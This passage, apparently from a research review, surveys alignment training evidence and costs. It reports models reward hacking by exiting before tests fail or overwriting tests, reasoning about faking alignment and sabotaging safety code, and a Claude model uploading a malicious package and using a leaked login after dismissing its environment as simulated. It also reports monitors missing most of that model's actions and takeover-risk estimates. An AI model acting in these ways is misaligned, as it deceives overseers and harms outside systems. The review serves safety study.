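Developers can influence that starting point. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining data cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI made its behaviour worse. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack can make the model do it more or less often. How well this works for leading models is less clear. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining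 generalize?* notes that earlier studies hadn't tested such methods at that scale or after the training that teaches models to reason.

Pachocki thinks the main weakness of relying on pretraining is that later training can undo its effects. If a model that generally thinks "aligned" thoughts is then trained to achieve very hard objectives, it may learn to distort those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objectives.

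The order of training can matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 simple agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze. Most trained on one object and then on another. The agents then had to choose between pairs of objects, many of which they had never seen. Their preferences were fairly consistent, and they still valued features of the first object after training on the second. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences significantly, even though the reward was correct throughout. These agents are far simpler than language models, but companies also train language models in stages, and the result suggests that an accurate reward in the last stage may not erase what the model learned earlier.

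### How reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

An inaccurate reward can do harm beyond teaching a model to cheat on the tasks where the reward is wrong. The best-known evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025).

Researchers taught a pretrained model ways to cheat at programming tasks, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in its prompt. One trick was to make the program exit before any test could fail, so the test system recorded a success. The researchers then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

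The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse in other ways at about the same time. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts corrected its behaviour in conversations but not in agentic tasks.

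The researchers then changed the training prompt to say that reward hacking was acceptable, a method they call "inoculation prompting". The model still cheated almost every time it could, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This is probably because a model rewarded for breaking the rules learns to break rules in general, while a model that has permission to cheat is only following instructions.

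*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the misbehaviour still spread. Permission in the prompt seems to work better than training on such documents.

A larger experiment by Anthropic suggests that the problem persists. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on production tasks that the company knew were hackable, then put it in a simplified simulation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. None of the eight production models tested ever attacked, but the specially trained model did in 38% of runs. That model seemed well behaved in tests without an obvious grader, so ordinary testing might have missed the damage.

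These findings make removing errors from the reward more valuable, and removing them is the main reason Brown-Cohen and Kenton give for training with debate. They worry that a model that gets away with cheating often enough will learn that the ends justify the means. By that reasoning, removing most errors should help even if some remain. If the wider harm were proportional to the amount of cheating, preventing 90% of the cheating and using inoculation to cut the spread of the rest by 75% would leave 2.5% of the harm.

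But the harm may not be proportional to the number of vulnerable tasks. A model can learn to exploit one remaining weakness whenever it appears, and researchers don't know how much cheating it takes to change a model's wider behaviour. A developer who fixes nine of ten vulnerable tasks may therefore get much less than 90% of the benefit.

Even a perfect check for successful cheating can leave a model with some tendency to cheat. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models could overwrite the tests that graded their code. The researchers used perfect labels to exclude from training every attempt that replaced the tests without otherwise solving the problem. Training still reinforced attempts that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution, and some that tried to replace the tests and failed, so the model was still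 learning to tamper. To prevent this, the researchers combined the exclusion with a monitor that raised many false alarms and so caught many of these attempts too.

### Correct rewards and wrong goals

A model can learn the wrong goal even if every reward is correct, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the standard example, from Langosco and colleagues in 2022, an agent received a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent skilfully ran to the end of the level anyway. The rewards in training had been correct, but they were the same whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Also in 2022, Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond this kind of agent.

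In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) found something similar in language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. A model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. After training a model, they tested it on questions with the options shuffled.

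Many models had learned the shortcut. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose A 94% of the time and answered only 31% of questions correctly, compared with 82% when trained on shuffled options. Some models could still do the mathematics. In 66% of its test answers, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked out the right number and then picked a different option, usually A. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size can't be the only factor, because the Llama model that learned it was larger than one of them.

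Training on shuffled options for another 200 steps fixed some models but not others. Two of the three runs of a small Qwen model still chose A about 84% of the time on general-knowledge questions. Before this extra training, Mishra and colleagues had also given that model a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B.

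Always picking A is a crude habit, very different from a plan to take over the world. Developers could also avoid the obvious flaw in this experiment by shuffling the options. The problem is harder when nobody notices that two goals have always led to the same behaviour in training, as helping people and pleasing an evaluator often do.

Barzdukas and colleagues built more deliberate examples. They taught a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled "A" correctly and refused those labelled "B", and Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on the A questions taught the model to act as Alice, so its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions.

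The researchers used the same idea to test continued training after deployment, which UK AISI's safety case relies on. They built a model that treated tasks from different years differently. Training on 2025 tasks improved its work on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027. Continued training corrected each problem only after it had appeared, which suggests why the safety case needs low stakes. The researchers built these faults in, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, not that they are likely.

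The reward model can misgeneralise too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many different reward models can fit the same correctly labelled comparisons, even with unlimited data. A reward model trained on the labels of a judge who never made a mistake could therefore still score new kinds of answer inaccurately.

### Reckless behaviour on real systems

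Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes a failure outside the laboratory. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity exercises that involved breaking into a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a login, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged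 signs of the real internet after only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and describes the model's willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task as recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

The cause is uncertain. Pachocki thinks a recent incident involving another company's model probably happened because training on hard objectives had taught the model to reason in a motivated way. Anthropic found milder biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, such as arguing that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. But its frequency fell from 3.4% of episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in training, which is some evidence that the reward was not steadily strengthening it.

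In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 also excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that a website or application was only simulated, which was true in those cases. A model that acts this way only when it takes its environment to be simulated may cause as little damage in training as a model that never does, but it becomes dangerous as soon as it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

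A lack of training tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure may also have contributed. Anthropic had built a few such tasks, which were impossible to complete legitimately, and trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a checkpoint in the middle of the run, using more of these tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1.

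When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that said they were in a simulation were right.

This case supports both sides. The critics are right that good behaviour in training and testing didn't carry over to an unfamiliar situation. But the problem shrank when Anthropic added well-chosen tasks with a clear reward, which is the kind of manageable fix that Leike and Karnofsky expect to work. Anthropic thinks current methods can probably correct these particular failures, but it considers robustly aligning extremely powerful models an unsolved problem.

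### How accurate is accurate enough?

The usual measure of a judge is average accuracy, the share of training episodes it scores correctly. A judge can do well on this measure and still fail completely on rare acts. Suppose that in a million training episodes, a model excuses reckless behaviour as simulated 0.025% of the time, as Mythos 5 did. If the judge wrongly approved all 250 of those episodes and scored every other one correctly, its average accuracy would still be 99.975%.

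High average reward accuracy is often enough to make a model more capable, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) even argues that some errors help training. But both sides' arguments about safety require more than high average accuracy.

A reward is accurate in the worst case if it has no weakness that a model can learn to exploit. Karnofsky and Leike need a limited version of this, in which no trick that a model of roughly human ability can find earns more reward than honest work. Irving and UK AISI's team want a far stricter version, with guarantees that would still hold for much stronger models.

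Accuracy on rare, high-stakes actions is a separate requirement. A judge might be able to score any attempt to disable monitoring perfectly, but this has no effect on what the model learns if the model never makes such an attempt in training. Karnofsky's argument therefore requires either that honesty on ordinary tasks carries over to these situations or that developers include enough similar situations in training. Cotra, Hubinger and Yudkowsky doubt that better scoring alone can achieve this.

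Measuring accuracy on rare actions is also difficult. To be 95% confident that a judge wrongly approves fewer than 1% of reckless acts, a developer would need to see it judge about 300 such acts without a mistake. If reckless acts occur in 0.025% of episodes, finding 300 would take about 1.2 million episodes. Developers can stage these situations instead, but models may detect that they are artificial. An AI judge may also be least reliable when the model has wrongly reasoned that its actions are acceptable. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it couldn't.

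How much error developers can tolerate depends on what the system can do. A bad decision by the offline AI researcher in UK AISI's safety case might produce only a flawed paper. The Claude models in the four incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run with internet access, so a single bad decision could harm people outside the exercise before anyone could correct it.

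## What the methods cost and what AI companies have put into them

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky gives no figure for "relatively moderate investments". He presumably means much less than heavy investment, since in the sentence before he suggests that AI companies might "invest heavily" in accurate reinforcement for reasons besides existential risk. For comparison, a discussion in *Buck's Shortform* puts a reasonable effort by a developer at perhaps 10% of its budget. A developer would spend the money mainly on computing power, researchers, and people who judge outputs. It might also have to release models later, which could hurt a company in a close race more than any of this spending.

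### Computing power and human judgement

The added training burden is best documented for debate. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and used about half of each batch for the critic. If learning were proportional to both the learning rate and the solver's share of the batch, the solver would learn an eighth as much per step. The real slowdown was probably smaller, because halving the batch mainly makes each update noisier, but the solver did need more steps to reach its peak. Even an eightfold slowdown would fall within the 2- to 10-fold range for which Irving thinks companies might need a pause.

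Using separate models for the solver and the critic would stop each role's learning from interfering with the other's, but would double the memory needed. The team also says that debate complicates the software and makes reinforcement learning harder in general. Debate therefore also takes researchers' time, including the time spent finding word limits that stopped the critic from taking over.

However, leaving out the critic to save computing power may not be worthwhile, because a developer who couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked might use the saved power for training that makes the model worse.

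An AI critique costs far less than a human review. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 300,000 episodes. At Lambert's price of less than a cent per AI judgement, eight judgements of each episode would cost under $24,000. If a critique cost ten times as much as a judgement, one critique per episode would add at most $30,000. The contractors who competed with CriticGPT took about 50 minutes to review a piece of code. At that speed, one human review per episode would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work for one person.

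A large AI company could easily afford occasional human audits. Reviewing one episode in a thousand would take 250 hours. If each audit took 100 times as long, as in Karnofsky's example of a deep dive, the total would be 25,000 hours, or $2.5 million at $100 an hour. Costs would be higher for today's long agent runs, because having an AI judge read a million tokens costs far more than a cent, and a person would need far more than 50 minutes to read them.

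The cost of these methods looks moderate as long as AI does most of the checking. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that the field has already passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep models safe, but that alignment has kept improving because models can monitor other models. This works because today's models show little sign of scheming or colluding. If that changed, developers would struggle even to measure alignment, and AI oversight would no longer be worth even its low cost.

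### What companies use in training

Some of the successful work so far has been small in scale. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike credits one researcher, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work that reduced agentic misalignment at Anthropic to almost nothing. His team also found that one of Opus 4.5's training datasets made the model much more aware of being tested. After the team removed it, the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned.

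Staff costs may be falling too. In an informal poll around the time of Opus 4.5's release, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The same tools presumably also help the teams that make models more capable, so they don't necessarily help alignment research keep up.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI invests heavily in AI graders that apply written principles, in data that builds on what models learn in pretraining, and in combinations of the two. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to benefit from some advances that OpenAI had been working on "for a long time", so some improvements take longer than the one at Anthropic.

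Google DeepMind includes "amplified oversight", its term for scalable oversight, in its first line of defence against misalignment. Its debate experiment is the most direct test of such a method in training, but it was done for research, on mathematics problems.

These accounts describe methods and results but not budgets. They also suggest that the improvements of 2025 and 2026 came mostly from simple methods, such as AI graders and better-chosen training data, rather than from task decomposition or debate. This is good news about the cost of aligning current models, but only indirect evidence for Karnofsky's claim, because it doesn't show what a moderate investment in the more ambitious methods would achieve.

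Companies may not need the ambitious methods for a while. A post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* argues that existing techniques, such as RLHF and training on written principles, can probably align early human-level AI "at least under ideal circumstances", without any deep breakthrough. The post accepts that ordinary attempts could still produce a misaligned system, and that researchers won't be able to predict reliably which ones will succeed. It also concedes that this approach largely gives up on principled arguments that would justify high confidence in a system's safety. UK AISI's team is looking for that kind of argument, so the two groups are in effect assessing what it takes to reach different levels of confidence.

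### A year of work on fuzzy tasks

Leike reports that Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for "a good chunk of 2025" and made little progress. This is probably the most important evidence about the resources these methods require, because Anthropic had skilled researchers, plenty of computing power and commercial reasons to succeed, since customers want AI that does research and writing well.

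The team doesn't know why it failed. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has reliable labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge to reason can't improve the results. If he is right, the problem is with the tests, and a developer would have to pay experts to label harder tasks on which careful thought makes a difference, which would be expensive but straightforward. Otherwise, the methods themselves may not work on fuzzy tasks, and spending more on them would achieve little.

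Leike suggests ways to manage without a solution. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment. In others, they could write a rubric, train against it, and revise it whenever models learn to exploit it. They could also have models try many ideas, including ones that a researcher with better judgement would have skipped, and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. These suggestions replace good judgement with computing power, which is attractive if computing power is easier to buy.

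A reader of his post doubted that the fuzzy parts can be separated like this. A model that writes research code makes many small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Subtle errors could be anywhere, and there is too much work to double-check all of it. On this view, human review would remain a large cost even after AI took over most of the research.

### Money from outside the companies

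Governments and philanthropists pay for some research that companies have less commercial reason to fund. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million (roughly $20 million) from the government and its partners. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, some of it conditional, is about eight times as large. Both sums are small compared with what the leading companies spend on computing power.

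Too little effort may have gone into existing methods as well. Greenblatt told Transformer that scalable oversight had exceeded his expectations, even though less effort had gone into it than he had hoped. His remark supports Karnofsky's view of the methods more than Karnofsky's view of the companies.

### Whether commercial motives are enough

Karnofsky expects companies to pay for accurate reinforcement partly for commercial reasons. Results from 2025 give him some support, since competition evidently didn't stop companies from reducing measured misbehaviour. Anthropic's misbehaviour scores fell over six months. Leike says that OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and that GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

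The scores may make the models look more aligned than they are. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. Leike's team examined one version of this worry, how much awareness of being tested affected its models' behaviour, and concluded that the effect was real but small compared with the improvement. Leike adds that he can't speak for other companies' models.

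In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

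This is good evidence that a company will accept a delay of some weeks because of alignment problems, but weaker evidence that companies will invest enough in accurate rewards. The tests caught problems that training had failed to prevent, and a company can only shelve a model for faults that its tests reveal.

Companies have also accepted delays in AI development after something went visibly wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and there was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Cotra notes that Anthropic has also reported slowing its reinforcement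 learning to improve safety.

Commercial motives can also have the opposite effect, as when Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5, which was trained without impossible tasks. Including the tasks would have cost little, but the model trained with them seemed less useful, a drawback that wouldn't appear in a safety research budget.

Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, doubts that companies will do enough without regulation. He thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Pachocki is more hopeful about incentives, because he expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much confidence developers have in their monitoring, which would give them a reason to improve it. But he also wants safety standards that governments or outside auditors enforce, so he doesn't seem to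 think incentives are enough.

### Is the risk low because of the investment?

Anthropic publishes assessments of the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. It based this rating on claims about what the models can do in secret, how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether the company's safeguards would prevent serious harm.

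The company's spending has paid off if the risk is low because training made the models trustworthy, but if the risk is low because the models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried, the company has mostly been lucky in its timing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, leans towards the second explanation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published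 evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change before publication. One of the reviewers was Beth Barnes, who had run the early debate experiments at OpenAI.

A second review suggests that the models' limited capability may not protect people for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If so, Anthropic may soon have to rely much more on the parts of its argument that METR found weakest.

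*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes the same pattern across the industry, with models becoming better aligned but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes that come with greater capability. The post calls for ways to turn large amounts of computing power into better honesty, monitoring and faithfulness to what people intend. It predicts that this will take many rounds of experiments, with AI assisting but not taking over.

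### How much more effort would change the risk

Published estimates of the return on effort differ widely. The forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author considered Karnofsky's 2022 scenario, in which a fairly cautious company has between six months and two years to prepare for transformative AI. They estimated the effect of losing half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent. Lifland thought this would remove about 3% of the chance of avoiding catastrophe (range 0.5–10%), while his co-author estimated 0.4% (range 0.1–2%). They expected doubling the effort to have an effect of similar size.

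Greenblatt thinks the risk of a misaligned AI takeover depends heavily on how much effort goes into reducing it. In a Redwood Research podcast, he put the overall chance at about 35%. He puts it at 7% for a world with international coordination and significant investment in safety. The table shows these estimates on a common scale, which assumes that his two figures are comparable.

| Forecaster | Change in effort | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
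|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Half the field disappears | 25% → 24.25% |
| Lifland's co-author | Half the field disappears | 56% → about 55.8% |
| Greenblatt | Political will for coordination and significant investment | 65% → 93% |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they describe very different changes. Going from Greenblatt's 93% back to 65% would remove about 30% of the chance of success. If each halving of effort removed 3%, it would take about 12 halvings, or a 4,000-fold cut, to lower the chance by as much. At 10% per halving, the top of Lifland's range, an elevenfold cut would be enough. UK AISI's team thinks it could keep ten times as many theorists busy, so an increase of that size is imaginable. Greenblatt's figure also assumes that governments cooperate, which a company can't buy.

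Lifland gave a low estimate because he thought success depended mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. His co-author thought the number of people working on it was probably either far too small or far more than necessary, so doubling it would seldom change the outcome. Still, a gain of 0.75 percentage points could be excellent value for money when the field is small and the possible loss is so large. Lifland also raised his estimate slightly while working on the forecast, because he came to think that doing plenty of alignment work in the final months might decide how well companies use AI to align more powerful AI.

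David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, suggests a different reason for low returns. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. If he is right, further alignment work can reduce that risk by 8 percentage points at most. Returns would then be low because much of the problem is already solved, whereas Lifland's reason is that much of it may be beyond anyone's control.

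Karnofsky's position overlaps with both Lifland's and Greenblatt's. He thinks people could be doomed even if their efforts go as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and fine even if those efforts go very badly. But he also thinks the outcome is uncertain enough to make extra effort especially valuable. A moderate investment could therefore be well worth making even if it is unlikely to be enough.
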